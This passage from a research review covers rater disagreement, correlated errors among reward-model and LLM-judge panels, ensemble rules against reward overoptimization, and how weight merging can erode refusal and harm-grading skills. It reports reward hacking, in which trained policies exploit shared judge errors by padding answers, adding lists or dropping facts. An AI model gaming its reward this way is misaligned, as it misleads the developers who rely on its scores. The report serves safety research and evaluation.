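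Some experiments find that removing ratings helps. *Users as Annotators* (2025) tried to filter out inattentive users before training. When the two responses in each pair came from different models, filtering raised the trained model's win rate over a baseline from 60% to 64%. When both came from the same model, inattentive users were harder to identify and filtering made no difference. Selecting users by their true attentiveness, which a developer could not observe, gave 67% in both cases. Real errors therefore harm training, and better ways of finding them would be valuable.

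Disagreement with other raters is a poor substitute for direct evidence of error. *RA-DPO* (2026), a study of sexism detection, selected training pairs by a score that included how well annotators agreed. This seldom did better than choosing the same amount of data at random. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025) reports more success with image generators. Its method, which gives less weight to labels that look like minority opinions, raised the study's quality scores more than a majority vote did. But a general quality score may rise whether the labels it downweighted were mistakes or reflected unusual tastes, so the result does not show which they were.

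### How much of the variation is known to be information

The evidence that disagreement carries information is strongest for judgments about hate speech and biased images, where a rater's experience bears directly on the question. Some groups repeatedly see harm that others miss, and outsiders err in different directions for different groups. Even there, researchers can trace only a small part of the disagreement to demographic traits, around 1% of the variance in the DIVE comparisons and a tenth of the prediction error in the work by Fleisig and colleagues. The rest is not all noise, since it includes individual values and experience as well as mistakes and changes of mind.

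DICES-350 shows that misread tasks, unclear rules and differences between groups all occur when people rate the safety of chatbot replies, but it doesn't show how common each is. Most disagreement about ordinary chatbot answers can plausibly be explained by taste or an unclear request. It is much less certain that those tastes last more than a few days, and slight preferences look especially unreliable.

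Developers could learn much more at little cost by repeating some questions. A developer buying 10,000 comparisons could use 500 of them to ask the same raters the same questions a few days later. If about 30% of the answers changed, and the repeats came from many different raters, the estimate of how often raters change their answers would be accurate to within about 4 percentage points. Comparing that rate with the rate of disagreement between raters would give the share of disagreement that is stable for that task. Asking a sample of the consistent dissenters how they understood the instructions would help separate misreadings from real differences in values.

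## Do the errors of several reward models cancel?

A reward model gives the same response the same score every time, so repeating the question can't show how much of the score was chance, as it can with a rater. The model's error on that response is fixed, and averaging reduces it only if other reward models err differently. But reward models often start from the same language model and learn from the same comparisons, so they may make the same mistakes. Panels of language models that grade responses directly have the same problem. Researchers often call both kinds of model "judges".

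### How correlation limits averaging

Suppose J judges score a response, and each score is the response's true quality plus an error with variance s². Let r be the average correlation between two judges' errors, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. The variance of the sum of the errors includes each error's own variance, s², and the covariance of every ordered pair of errors, which averages r × s². There are J errors and J(J − 1) ordered pairs, and averaging again divides the variance of the sum by J²:

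variance of the mean = (J × s² + J(J − 1) × r × s²) / J² = s² × (1/J + r(J − 1)/J)

If r is 0, this variance equals the s²/J from the case for averaging. With four judges and r at 0.5, it is s² × (0.25 + 0.375), or 0.625 s². Since 1/0.625 is 1.6, averaging the four judges reduces variance as much as averaging 1.6 independent ones would. In general, J judges are equivalent to J / (1 + (J − 1) × r) independent judges. As J grows, the variance falls towards r × s² but never below it.

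| Correlation r | Worth of 4 judges | Worth of 10 judges | Worth of 100 judges | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Averaging four judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 reduces error more than averaging any number of judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. A developer whose judges are similar therefore gains more from making them different than from adding more like them.

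The floor exists because each judge's error behaves like the sum of a common error, shared by all the judges, with variance r × s², and an individual error with variance (1 − r) × s². Averaging shrinks only the individual errors. The common error can change the ranking of responses only if it varies from one response to another, for instance if all the judges overrate long answers.

### Disagreement shows only the errors that cancel

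Developers sometimes use disagreement among judges to decide how far to trust their mean. One measure is the average squared distance of the scores from the mean. A common error moves all the scores together, so it has no effect on these distances. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show that the expected disagreement is

s² × (1 − r) × (J − 1)/J

For four judges with r at 0.5, disagreement is 0.375 s² and the error variance of their mean is 0.625 s². The two add up to s², so disagreement measures the part of the judges' errors that averaging removes. If r were 0.9, disagreement would drop to 0.075 s² and the error variance of the mean would rise to 0.925 s². The judges would nearly always agree, but their mean would be almost as inaccurate as a single judge.

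No other statistic computed from the scores can fill this gap. Let q(a) be the true quality of response a, and let e_j(a) be judge j's error, so that the judge's score is q(a) + e_j(a). For any function h(a) of the response, suppose instead that the true quality were q(a) + h(a) and every judge's error were e_j(a) − h(a). Every judge would still give every response the same score, so the scores can't show which description is right. Assuming that errors average to zero does not help, because h can also average to zero.

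For example, four judges might all score long answers 2 points higher than short ones. The scores would be the same whether long answers really are 2 points better or all four judges overrate them by 2 points.

To tell these cases apart, a developer needs an assumption about how the errors arise or evidence from outside the panel, such as math answers that a program can check. Researchers often use a stronger judge for this, but that judge's mistakes then look like errors shared by the whole panel. In a simulation by Afrin and Shihab, the mean of four judges had a true error variance of 0.625. Estimating it against one noisy reference judge gave 1.63. Using two reference judges with independent errors corrected the estimate to 0.62.

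Real reference judges may not agree at all. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families and found that their scores for mathematics answers had a rank correlation of 0.42. On open-ended prompts the correlation was −0.21, so the models tended slightly to rank responses in opposite orders.

### Searching for high scores exploits the shared errors

The variance of the mean describes its error on a typical response, but selection and training favour the responses that score highest. In the earlier example of 100 equally good responses, averaging four independent reward models cut the overestimate of the top choice from about 2.5 points to 1.25. If r is 0.5, the mean of four has a standard deviation of √0.625, or 0.79, and overrates its top choice by about 2.0 points. With 1,000 candidates instead of 100, the overestimate grows to about 2.6 points, so searching ten times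 as many candidates cancels the benefit of averaging four models.

Afrin and Shihab prove that if the error of the mean has variance v, and large errors are no more common than under a bell curve, the expected overestimate for the best-scoring of K responses is at most √(2v × ln K). On average, the selected response is worse than the truly best one by at most twice that amount. The selected response scores at least as high as the truly best one, so its error must exceed the other's by at least the difference in quality.

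The limit grows slowly with K, but it assumes that the errors stay as small as they were when the developer measured v. Reinforcement learning changes the policy and may lead it to produce unusual responses on which all the judges make much larger errors.

### Mean, minimum and variance penalty

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared three ways to combine the scores of several reward models, called an ensemble: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance, where λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ at 0.5, scores of 8, 8, 8 and 0 have a mean of 6 and a variance of 12, so the reward is 0. The variance penalty also applies when the outlying score is high. Scores of 6, 6, 6 and 10 give a reward of 5.5, while four scores of 6 give a reward of 6.

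The researchers used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human raters to label pairs of responses. In some runs, they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. They then trained five much smaller reward models on the same labelled pairs. All five started from the same language model and differed only in their random seed.

In one test, the policy wrote up to 12,500 responses to each prompt, and the ensemble selected the one with the highest combined score. The 7-billion-parameter model scored the selected response. All three rules did better than a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped ones. With flipped labels, however, using the mean to choose from more responses eventually led to worse selections. This did not happen with the minimum or the variance penalty.

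The researchers also trained policies by reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, which limits how far the policy moves from its starting point, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced reward hacking but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, stopping it required a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

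Disagreement among the five reward models helps explain why the mean was weaker. With flipped labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold during training on the mean, but only by about 20% during training with the variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean was moving towards responses that only some of the reward models overrated. Using the minimum score can block such responses because at least one score is still low.

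This experiment could not test for errors that come from the raters, because the same large model produced the labels and judged the results. Any bias it had, such as one towards long answers, would have counted as quality.

### Does different pretraining make errors independent?

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preferences to test whether ensembles work better when their members differ more. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, varying the random starting weights and the sample of training text. For each task, they then fine-tuned every model five times, which gave 25 reward models per size.

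The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they often picked different responses as the best of many. When the largest reward models each chose the best of 16 summaries, two models with the same pretraining agreed 57% of the time, and two with different pretraining agreed 40% of the time.

The researchers also used the other reward models to score each one's choices. When a reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its pick 2.2 points above an average summary. The gain was 89% as large when measured by reward models with the same pretraining, and 76% as large when measured by those with different pretraining. This difference suggests that models with the same pretraining share errors that others do not.

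The researchers next combined five of the largest reward models and used the ensemble to select the best of 64 summaries or the best of 32 assistant replies. They then used a larger reward model to measure how often the selected response beat one from the policy without selection.

| Reward used for selection | Summaries | Assistant replies |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Same pretraining, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
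| Same pretraining, minimum | 86.8% | 78.8% |
| Different pretraining, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Different pretraining, mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Different pretraining, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

Every ensemble beat the single reward model, and the mean was the best rule in both tasks. For summaries, different pretraining improved the mean by 2.7 points, more than the 1.7 points that separated the mean from the minimum. For assistant replies, the choice of rule mattered more than the pretraining. But with the smallest reward models, the minimum and the mean minus the standard deviation did slightly better than the mean on summaries.

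Different pretraining helped more under strong optimisation. The researchers trained the assistant by reinforcement learning with the smallest reward models, then repeated the training with half the KL penalty. Halving the penalty lowered the larger reward model's rating of the assistant from 1.03 to −0.35 with a single reward model, and from 1.50 to 0.04 with the mean of five that shared their pretraining, but only from 1.75 to 1.22 with the mean of five that had different pretraining.

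But the reward models all shared some errors. In the human preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies contained lists. After the assistant was trained on the mean of five reward models with different pretraining, about half of its replies did. Summaries of online posts doubled in length. When policies were trained for factual accuracy, their news summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims contains fewer errors. Policies trained on the individual reward models changed in similar ways, so combining the models did not prevent these changes.

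Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that disagreement within an ensemble measures uncertainty well on responses that resemble the training data, but not on very different ones. If raters slightly prefer the longer of two short summaries, every reward model may learn that longer is better and apply this to lengths that no rater saw. The models' scores then agree, so a variance penalty doesn't correct the error.

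The larger reward model used to evaluate these results was trained on the same preference data, so it may have missed some shared errors. Ensembles also did better when evaluated with a separate language model that was not trained on the data, but this evaluation detected more reward hacking.

### Later tests of the combining rule

Fu and Xue also compared the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty, using four small reward models, and found that none was consistently best. On preferences about answers to web questions, the mean agreed with the labels 51% of the time, barely better than guessing, while the minimum agreed 61% of the time and the variance penalty 60%. But when they trained policies on a different dataset, the policy trained on the mean did best against a common opponent.

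Training each model on different data is another way to make errors more independent. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, split a preference dataset into equal parts and trained one policy on each. They combined the policies using a form of minimum, so a response was likely only if every policy gave it a reasonable probability. A policy trained with ordinary direct preference optimisation (DPO) improved for a few passes through the data and then got worse, whereas the combined policy, with enough policies in it, improved and then levelled off.

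Splitting the data makes each model less accurate. If error variance is inversely proportional to the amount of data, training each of J models on 1/J of the data multiplies each model's variance by J, and averaging their estimates only brings the variance back to that of one model trained on all the data. Taking the minimum estimate can still help, because with enough separate estimates at least one probably does not overrate a given response. In Barla and colleagues' analysis, the best number of models is the smallest that makes this likely. In their experiments, adding more reduced performance for two of the language models they tested. Because they changed the data split, the training objective and the combining rule together, their comparison with DPO does not show how much taking the minimum contributed.

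In August 2026, Afrin and Shihab compared six rules for combining reward models' scores on the same responses. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 320 school mathematics problems, and five reward models scored them. The correct solutions were known, so measuring quality did not require another judge. The researchers used 200 problems to fit and check the rules, and the other 120 to test them.

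| Rule for choosing among 32 answers | Correct choices on 120 problems |
|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 9 |
| CARE, which tries to remove shared errors statistically | 11 |
| Plain mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Mean with a penalty for disagreement | 13 |
| Mean weighted to reduce correlated errors | 13 |

None of the other rules for combining scores differed from the plain mean by more than chance could explain. The mean of five reward models was correct 2.8 percentage points more often than a single reward model was on average (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8 points), and it overrated the selected answers less.

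The test is too small to show that the rules are equally good. Only about 3% of the language model's answers were correct, and only 44 of the 120 test problems had a correct answer among its 32 answers. The results are compatible with some of the rules beating the mean by about 4 percentage points. They come from one task and one language model.

### How many independent votes a panel holds

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used the formula for correlated errors to estimate how many independent votes a panel of language models is worth. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and a model's answer counted as an error if it differed from the most common human label. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391,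 so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above about 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the models all agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for models with independent errors. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. If the models had the same individual error rates but independent errors, the majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time.

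More elaborate voting rules closed at most 11% of this gap across four datasets. Another rule did better on one dataset but did worse than the majority vote on another. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. Using models from different developers did not guarantee independent errors either, since the two models with the most similar errors were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

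Some of these shared errors may be defensible answers. If 55 people choose one label and 45 choose another, a panel that picks the second is counted as wrong. But on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.67 votes. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may make less similar errors.

Other researchers have found similarly low numbers. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check labels for products sold online. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models on language questions like Kohli's and on judging whether online comments were toxic. Afrin and Shihab measured four reward models from three families.

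| Source | Panel | Task | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 language models | Language questions | 2.2 to 2.5 |
| Kohli | 9 language models | Choosing the better of two responses | 2.0 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 model and prompt combinations | Product labels | 2.6 |
| Li and colleagues | 32 language models | Language questions | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| Li and colleagues | 32 language models | Toxic comments | 1.7 |
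| Afrin and Shihab | 4 reward models | Scoring responses | 1.5 to 1.6 |

The figure for the reward models may be too low, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another reward model, and that model's own mistakes can look like errors shared by the models being tested.

A panel with a low number can still be useful. The *SynthAVE* panel was more accurate than every one of its members, and a panel worth 2.6 judges has about 60% less error variance than a typical member. Kohli's panels did worse than their best member on three of the four datasets, which can happen when some members are much more accurate than others. But a developer can identify the best member only by checking the members' answers against correct ones.

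Li and colleagues also measured how closely the split of votes in a panel of models matched the split among people. On the language questions, a panel of 32 models matched it about as well as two to four randomly chosen people would. On toxic comments, the panel did only as well as 1.5 people. A developer who replaces human raters with a large panel of models to preserve a range of opinion may therefore preserve very little of it.

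Choosing judges that make different errors can help. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced up to two members with less accurate models whose errors differed. The majority vote became 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate. These small gains were measured on the same items used to choose the replacements, so they may shrink on new items.

### When the combining rule matters

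Suppose a padded answer deserves a 4, and all four judges give it an 8. The mean, the median and the minimum are all 8, and there is no variance to penalise. Changing how the scores are combined cannot help, because the judges' errors are not independent. The developer needs a judge that does not overrate padding.

The combining rule does matter for the fatal drug dose, which one reward model correctly scores 0 and the other three score 8. The median is 8, which loses the warning entirely, while the mean is 6, which only weakens it, and the minimum is 0, which preserves it.

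A developer may need both a different judge and a different rule for combining scores. If nine judges overrate a response by 4 points and a tenth scores it correctly, the mean still overrates it by 3.6 points. Using the minimum score instead removes the whole error, but the developer will also reject good responses if the tenth judge sometimes scores them too low. Using the minimum helps little if the tenth judge is nearly a copy of the others.

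The number of independent votes does not show whether a panel contains a judge that can give such a warning, because a judge that differs from the others on only one response in a thousand hardly changes the average correlation. Such rare cases affect average quality and win rates just as little, so the mean's good results in these experiments do not show that it handles rare harm well.

In Eisenstein and colleagues' tests with the largest reward models, using the minimum score instead of the mean lowered the win rate by 0.5 to 2.4 points. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how often a lone low score correctly indicates harm and how serious the harm would be. Researchers could test this by including one judge that can recognise a particular harm and counting how often each rule selects the harmful response.

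## Does merging weights preserve safety behaviour?

A developer who averages several reward models' scores can still see that one of them gave a response a 0. Merging the models' weights removes that option because it leaves only one model. Suppose one model has learned to refuse dangerous requests and another has learned to grade how dangerous they are. The developer has to test the merged model to find out whether it does both.

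### Task vectors and the rules for merging them

A task vector is a fine-tuned model's weights minus the weights of the model it started from, so it records everything that fine-tuning changed. Developers can merge two models that share a starting point by adding a fraction of each task vector to the starting weights:

merged weights = starting weights + λ₁ × (task vector 1) + λ₂ × (task vector 2)

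Ordinary averaging sets both fractions to ½. Task arithmetic, which Ilharco and colleagues introduced, lets the developer choose the fractions freely.

The length of a task vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) measures how far fine-tuning moved the weights. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, −1 if they point in opposite directions, and 0 if they are orthogonal (at right angles).

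Yadav and colleagues designed a rule called TIES to stop task vectors from interfering with each other, and *TIES-Merging* (2023) reports that it produces better merged models across a variety of tasks. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) describes how the rule works. First, the developer sets the smallest entries in each task vector to zero, assuming they are mostly noise. Next, the developer adds up the models' remaining entries for each weight, and the sign of the total determines whether that weight should rise or fall. Finally, the developer averages only the entries with the same sign as the total, scales the result and adds it to the starting weights.

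DARE, which Song and Zheng group with TIES, deletes entries at random instead of by size. It sets each entry to zero with probability p, then divides the remaining entries by 1 − p to keep the average change the same. With p at 0.9, an entry of 0.2 becomes 2 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. Two models' entries for the same weight are then both kept only 1% of the time, so they rarely conflict. DARE-TIES adds the sign vote from TIES after the random deletion.

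The following example has only two weights. In both columns, the task vectors are orthogonal and the refusal vector is 4.5 times as long as the grading vector.

| | Models change different weights | Models change the same weights |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal vector | (0.9, 0) | (0.9, 0.9) |
| Grading vector | (0, 0.2) | (0.2, −0.2) |
| Plain average | (0.45, 0.1) | (0.55, 0.35) |
| TIES | (0.9, 0.2) | (0.55, 0.9) |
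| TIES variant with one cut-off of 0.5 | (0.9, 0) | (0.55, 0.9) |

The plain average contains exactly half of each vector in both columns. TIES keeps both vectors whole when the models change different weights, because each weight then has only one change to average. When they change the same weights, the longer vector determines the sign of the second weight's merged change, and TIES discards the grading model's change there.

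TIES does damage here beyond that one deletion. The share of a task vector that the merged change contains is the dot product of the two, divided by the task vector's squared length. In the right-hand column, the TIES result contains 81% of the refusal vector and −88% of the grading vector, so it moves the model away from what the grading model learned. This happens because TIES halves the refusal model's change where the two models agree and keeps all of it where they disagree.

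The last row follows a simplified version of TIES in *SimMerge* (2026), which uses one cut-off for both models. If neither model's change to a weight reaches the cut-off, the merged model leaves that weight unchanged. In the left-hand column, this deletes the whole grading vector. The original TIES would keep that vector's largest entries, even though the vector is short, because it trims each vector separately.

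### Half an update is not half a behaviour

When a behaviour depends on a threshold, applying half of a fine-tuning update can preserve the behaviour fully or remove it entirely. Suppose a model refuses a request when an internal danger signal exceeds 1, and fine-tuning raises that signal from 0 to 3 for a plainly dangerous request and from 0 to 1.6 for a subtler one. If half the update produces half the signal, the values become 1.5 and 0.8, so the model still refuses the first request but answers the second, which it would have refused after the full update. The loss can also compound across layers, as with the rare features in averaged reward models, so halving the changes in two successive layers may leave only a quarter of the effect.

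In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) test this cleanly by merging instruction-tuned models with their own base models. The base model has no task vector of its own, so the merge only scales down what instruction tuning added, and no second skill interferes. They wanted to repair calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, because instruction tuning had made the models far too confident. On one set of difficult science questions, the models' average confidence had risen from about 40% to over 90%, with little change in accuracy.

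A halfway merge of the base and instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 3 12B worked well by this standard. On a broad knowledge test, the calibration error was 0.02 for the base model, 0.53 for the instruction-tuned model and 0.27 for the merge. The merge also answered 44.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 42.4% for the base model and 39.8% for the instruction-tuned model. But the merge kept much more of what instruction tuning had added to some other behaviours than to others.

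| Test | Base model | Halfway merge | Instruction-tuned | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult reasoning tasks | 54.3 | 61.7 | 63.3 | 83% |
| Hard competition mathematics | 16.3 | 43.0 | 55.8 | 68% |
| Following explicit instructions | 19.4 | 47.5 | 77.1 | 49% |
| Safety on ToxiGen, a hate-speech benchmark | 43.2 | 43.3 | 86.4 | under 1% |

Even a merge with 90% of the update kept only 35% of the gain on ToxiGen, although it kept 98% of the gain in following instructions. The ToxiGen score stayed within 0.1 points of the base model's until the merge contained more than half the update. This may be because the test has a floor and cannot detect small improvements. Hu and colleagues suggest the halfway merge as a simple default for accuracy and calibration, but a developer who used it would lose the measured safety gain.

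They do warn that any such merge needs thorough safety testing. They also argue that merging adds no new risk, since anyone can already download the base model, and they say that no merge was less safe than its base. That last claim is not quite right for Qwen 2.5, the other model they tested for safety. Its merges scored between 57.8 and 59.3 on ToxiGen, slightly below the base model's 60.3 and far below the instruction-tuned model's 82.8. The instruction-tuned model is the more relevant comparison for someone replacing an instruction-tuned assistant with a merged one.

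### Refusal survives and grading does not

*Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues, July 2026) reports the most direct test of merging two safety skills. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. One learned from about 9,000 medical prompts to grade harmfulness on a four-level scale, and the other learned from about 262,000 examples to refuse jailbreaks. The researchers then merged the two with equal weights in four ways. One was SLERP, which averages along an arc instead of a straight line and gives almost the same result when two models are this similar.

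| Model | Harm graded correctly | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Grading model | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusal model | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Plain average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

All four merged models refused nearly as many jailbreaks as the refusal model, but none graded harm well. The plain average kept 88% of the gain from refusal training and 16% of the gain from grading training, though it contained half of each task vector.

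The two task vectors were almost exactly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of 0.011. Across layers, the refusal vector's length ranged from 0.84 to 1.41 and the grading vector's from 0.20 to 0.35, so the refusal vector was four to five times longer. Where the two vectors would move a weight in opposite directions, the refusal vector's direction prevailed 73.5% of the time. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that the longer vector overwrote the shorter one, especially under TIES and DARE-TIES. They attribute this partly to trimming, but TIES trims each vector separately, so the sign vote is a more likely cause.

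Much of the difference in length probably arose because the refusal model had about 29 times as many training examples, so the researchers retrained it on 9,000 examples and repeated the merges. The share of its weights that had moved by more than 0.002 fell from 0.10% to 0.002%. Before merging, the retrained model refused 77.0% of jailbreaks.

Grading fell slightly under the plain average, from 12.7% to 10.5%, and stayed below 1% under TIES, which suggests that length alone had not caused the problem. DARE-TIES reversed its earlier result, grading 20.0% of prompts correctly and refusing only 29.2% of jailbreaks. The starting model already refused 28.7%, so this merge had lost almost everything the refusal model had learned, and it still graded poorly.

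Vector length therefore seems to affect which skill survives merging, particularly under DARE-TIES, but it does not fully explain why grading collapsed. The retrained refusal model was also weaker on its own, so the experiment changed both vector length and the strength of the model. Choudhary and colleagues propose rescaling the original vectors to equal length before merging them, which would isolate the effect of length.

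Another useful control would be to merge the grading model with the starting model alone, as Hu and colleagues did with theirs. If half the grading vector produced only about 10% accuracy, dilution would explain the loss under plain averaging, but if it produced 60%, the refusal vector would have caused it.

The merged models' grading scores were worse than chance, since guessing among four levels would be right about 25% of the time. The models were probably refusing or answering in ordinary prose instead of giving a grade, so the test doesn't show whether they had lost the ability to recognise harm or had only stopped reporting it. The grading model answers a harmful prompt with a grade, while the refusal model declines it, so some loss from merging them may be unavoidable unless the prompt makes clear which response the user wants.

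The researchers searched for the attention heads (components that move information between words) that each model needed for its task, but this did not reveal the loss. Every merged model still relied on 49% to 65% of the heads that the grading model had needed, yet none graded more than 12.9% of prompts correctly. Under DARE-TIES, only 5 of the 17 heads that the refusal model alone had needed were still necessary, but refusal stayed at 85.3%.

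Choudhary and colleagues present the work as a case study. It covers one small model and one pair of tasks. They always merged the models with equal weights and did not test general abilities. Merging the same two models with unequal weights might preserve both skills better.

### Merging with a less safe model

Researchers first studied the simpler case where only some of the merged models are safe. In "Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch" (2024), Hammoud and colleagues showed that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can make the result unsafe. This matters in practice because people often fine-tune a model for mathematics or code without repeating its safety training, then merge it with a general assistant.

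Later tests show how much safety such merges lose. *LED-Merging* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often harmful requests succeeded against models built on Llama 3. They succeeded 21.5% of the time against the general assistant and 61.3% of the time against a code model. Merging the two gave rates of 38.0% with task arithmetic and 45.0% with TIES, close to the midpoint of 41.4%, so the merged models lost some, but not all, of the assistant's safety. With models built on Mistral, TIES produced a merge that was less safe than either of its sources.

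Ma and colleagues designed LED-Merging to protect the weights that matter most for each skill, including safety. The developer needs a small set of example questions and answers for each skill. The developer then multiplies each weight by its gradient, which measures how quickly the model's error on the examples changes as the weight changes. The size of this product estimates how much the error would change if the weight were set to zero. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02 scores 0.01, and a weight of 0.01 with a gradient of 0.3 scores 0.003, so the first counts as more important.

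The developer scores the weights of both the fine-tuned model and the base model, and selects those that rank highly in both. If the same weight is selected for two skills, the method drops it from both task vectors. The developer then merges only each skill's changes to the remaining weights. This avoids one weakness of TIES, because a small change to an important weight can survive even when another model changes that weight much more.

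The results for Mistral show a large gain in safety and what it cost.

| Mistral model | Harmful requests that succeeded | School mathematics solved |
|---|---|---|
| General assistant | 54.8% | 50.2% |
| Mathematics model | 46.0% | 75.4% |
| Task arithmetic | 55.8% | 60.9% |
| TIES | 62.0% | 59.2% |
| LED-Merging | 16.0% | 50.3% |
| LED-Merging, contested weights kept | 63.0% | 72.9% |

LED-Merging produced by far the safest model, but it solved no more school mathematics than the assistant had before the merge. The last two rows show that both effects come from the contested weights. Keeping these weights preserved most of the mathematics gain but none of the safety gain, while dropping them preserved the safety gain but lost the mathematics gain. Ma and colleagues found that the weights most important for safety overlap heavily with those most important for mathematics and code, so separating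 the skills means discarding much of what each model learned.

According to the paper's abstract, the method preserves 95% of the models' usefulness, with a score of 52.4% on school mathematics as an example. That score comes from merging three Llama 3 models and is only 66% of the mathematics model's 79.0%. The general assistant scored higher still, at 81.1%. The method did better with code. A merge of the Llama 3 assistant and the code model scored 47.2% on one programming test, compared with 33.6% for the code model alone, and 37.8% on another, compared with 42.7%. Harmful requests to this merge succeeded only 14.8% of the time.

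It is also unclear why the merged Mistral model was so much safer than either of its sources, since the method was meant only to preserve safety. A model can appear safer because it has become less capable, and Ma and colleagues note that some of their other merges seemed safe only because they could no longer follow instructions. They tested harmful requests, mathematics and code. Testing how often the merged model refuses harmless requests would help show whether it was overcautious.

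### When a merge keeps, dilutes or overwrites a behaviour

A merge is most likely to keep a behaviour that all its sources share. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) started from the instruction-tuned Llama 3 model, which gave safe replies to 91.2% of the prompts in a safety test. They trained several versions of it on different preference data for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and each version still gave safe replies at least about 90% of the time. The plain average of their weights scored 91.7%. A behaviour that only one source has can also survive if a smaller update to the weights still produces it, as happened with refusal in the experiment by Choudhary and colleagues.

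Dilution occurs when a merge shrinks an update below the size that the behaviour needs. The loss of ToxiGen safety in merges of the base and instruction-tuned models is a clear case, because no other task vector was present. Adding more models makes dilution worse. A developer can give extra weight to a model with a rare skill, but only after noticing that the skill matters.

Overwriting happens when another model's changes disrupt a behaviour that would have survived dilution alone. The risk is greater when the other task vector is much longer, changes the same weights and produces a different response to the same prompt. The grading experiment had all three features, but without the control described above, nobody can tell how much of its loss came from overwriting. Near-zero cosine similarity gives little protection, because two vectors can be orthogonal overall and still conflict at half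 the weights they both change.

### Why one safety score can miss the loss

Yang and colleagues also compared merging with the more usual approach of training one model on a mixture of all the preference data. They tested 12 existing merging methods, three ways of mixing data, and their own merging method, RESM. On their combined measure of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, RESM improved the Llama 3 model by 15.0%, compared with 10.2% for the best data mixture.

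The harmlessness part of that measure averages two tests. One measures how often the model replies safely to dangerous prompts, and the other how often it answers harmless prompts that look alarming. RESM's lead on harmlessness came entirely from refusing fewer of the harmless prompts. It raised the score on that test from the original model's 27.0% to 69.3%, while the best data mixture reached 50.1%. On dangerous prompts, RESM replied safely slightly less often than the original model (89.9% against 91.2%), and the data mixture did so slightly more often (92.1%).

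The gap was larger in a second experiment, where the researchers trained the model in stages and merged the results. Task arithmetic improved the harmlessness score by 44.7%, but unsafe replies rose from 8.8% to 13.9%. A developer who saw only the combined score would conclude that the merge had made the model much safer. With Mistral, however, merging with RESM improved results on both tests and produced more safe replies than the best data mixture.

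Averaging scores would also hide the loss of harm grading. If a developer averaged the three measures from that experiment, the grading model would score 59.3 and its plain merge with the refusal model would score 58.3. The averages differ by only one point, even though grading falls by 64 points, because the gain in refusal offsets the fall. A developer who tested only refusal would also miss the loss.

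Good average scores can also hide faults that appear in only some responses. Qing, Hsiung and colleagues (2026), in *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge*, tested task arithmetic, TIES and DARE-TIES on sixteen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They found that merging could cause local breakdowns in the generated text even when overall performance appeared to improve.

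Even a safety test may miss the loss of a rare skill. Suppose 10 of its 1,000 prompts concern dangerous drug combinations, and only one of the source models learned to recognise them. If the merge erases that skill, the overall score falls by at most one percentage point, and a small improvement on the other 990 prompts would cancel the drop. The developer would see the loss only by scoring those ten prompts separately before and after the merge. Even then, ten prompts are too few to detect a partial loss reliably.

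## What does training on a consensus keep and discard?

A developer can combine several teacher models' predictions for each next word, instead of merging their weights, and train a new student model on the resulting text. What the student learns depends on whether the combining rule averages the predictions or requires the teachers to agree.

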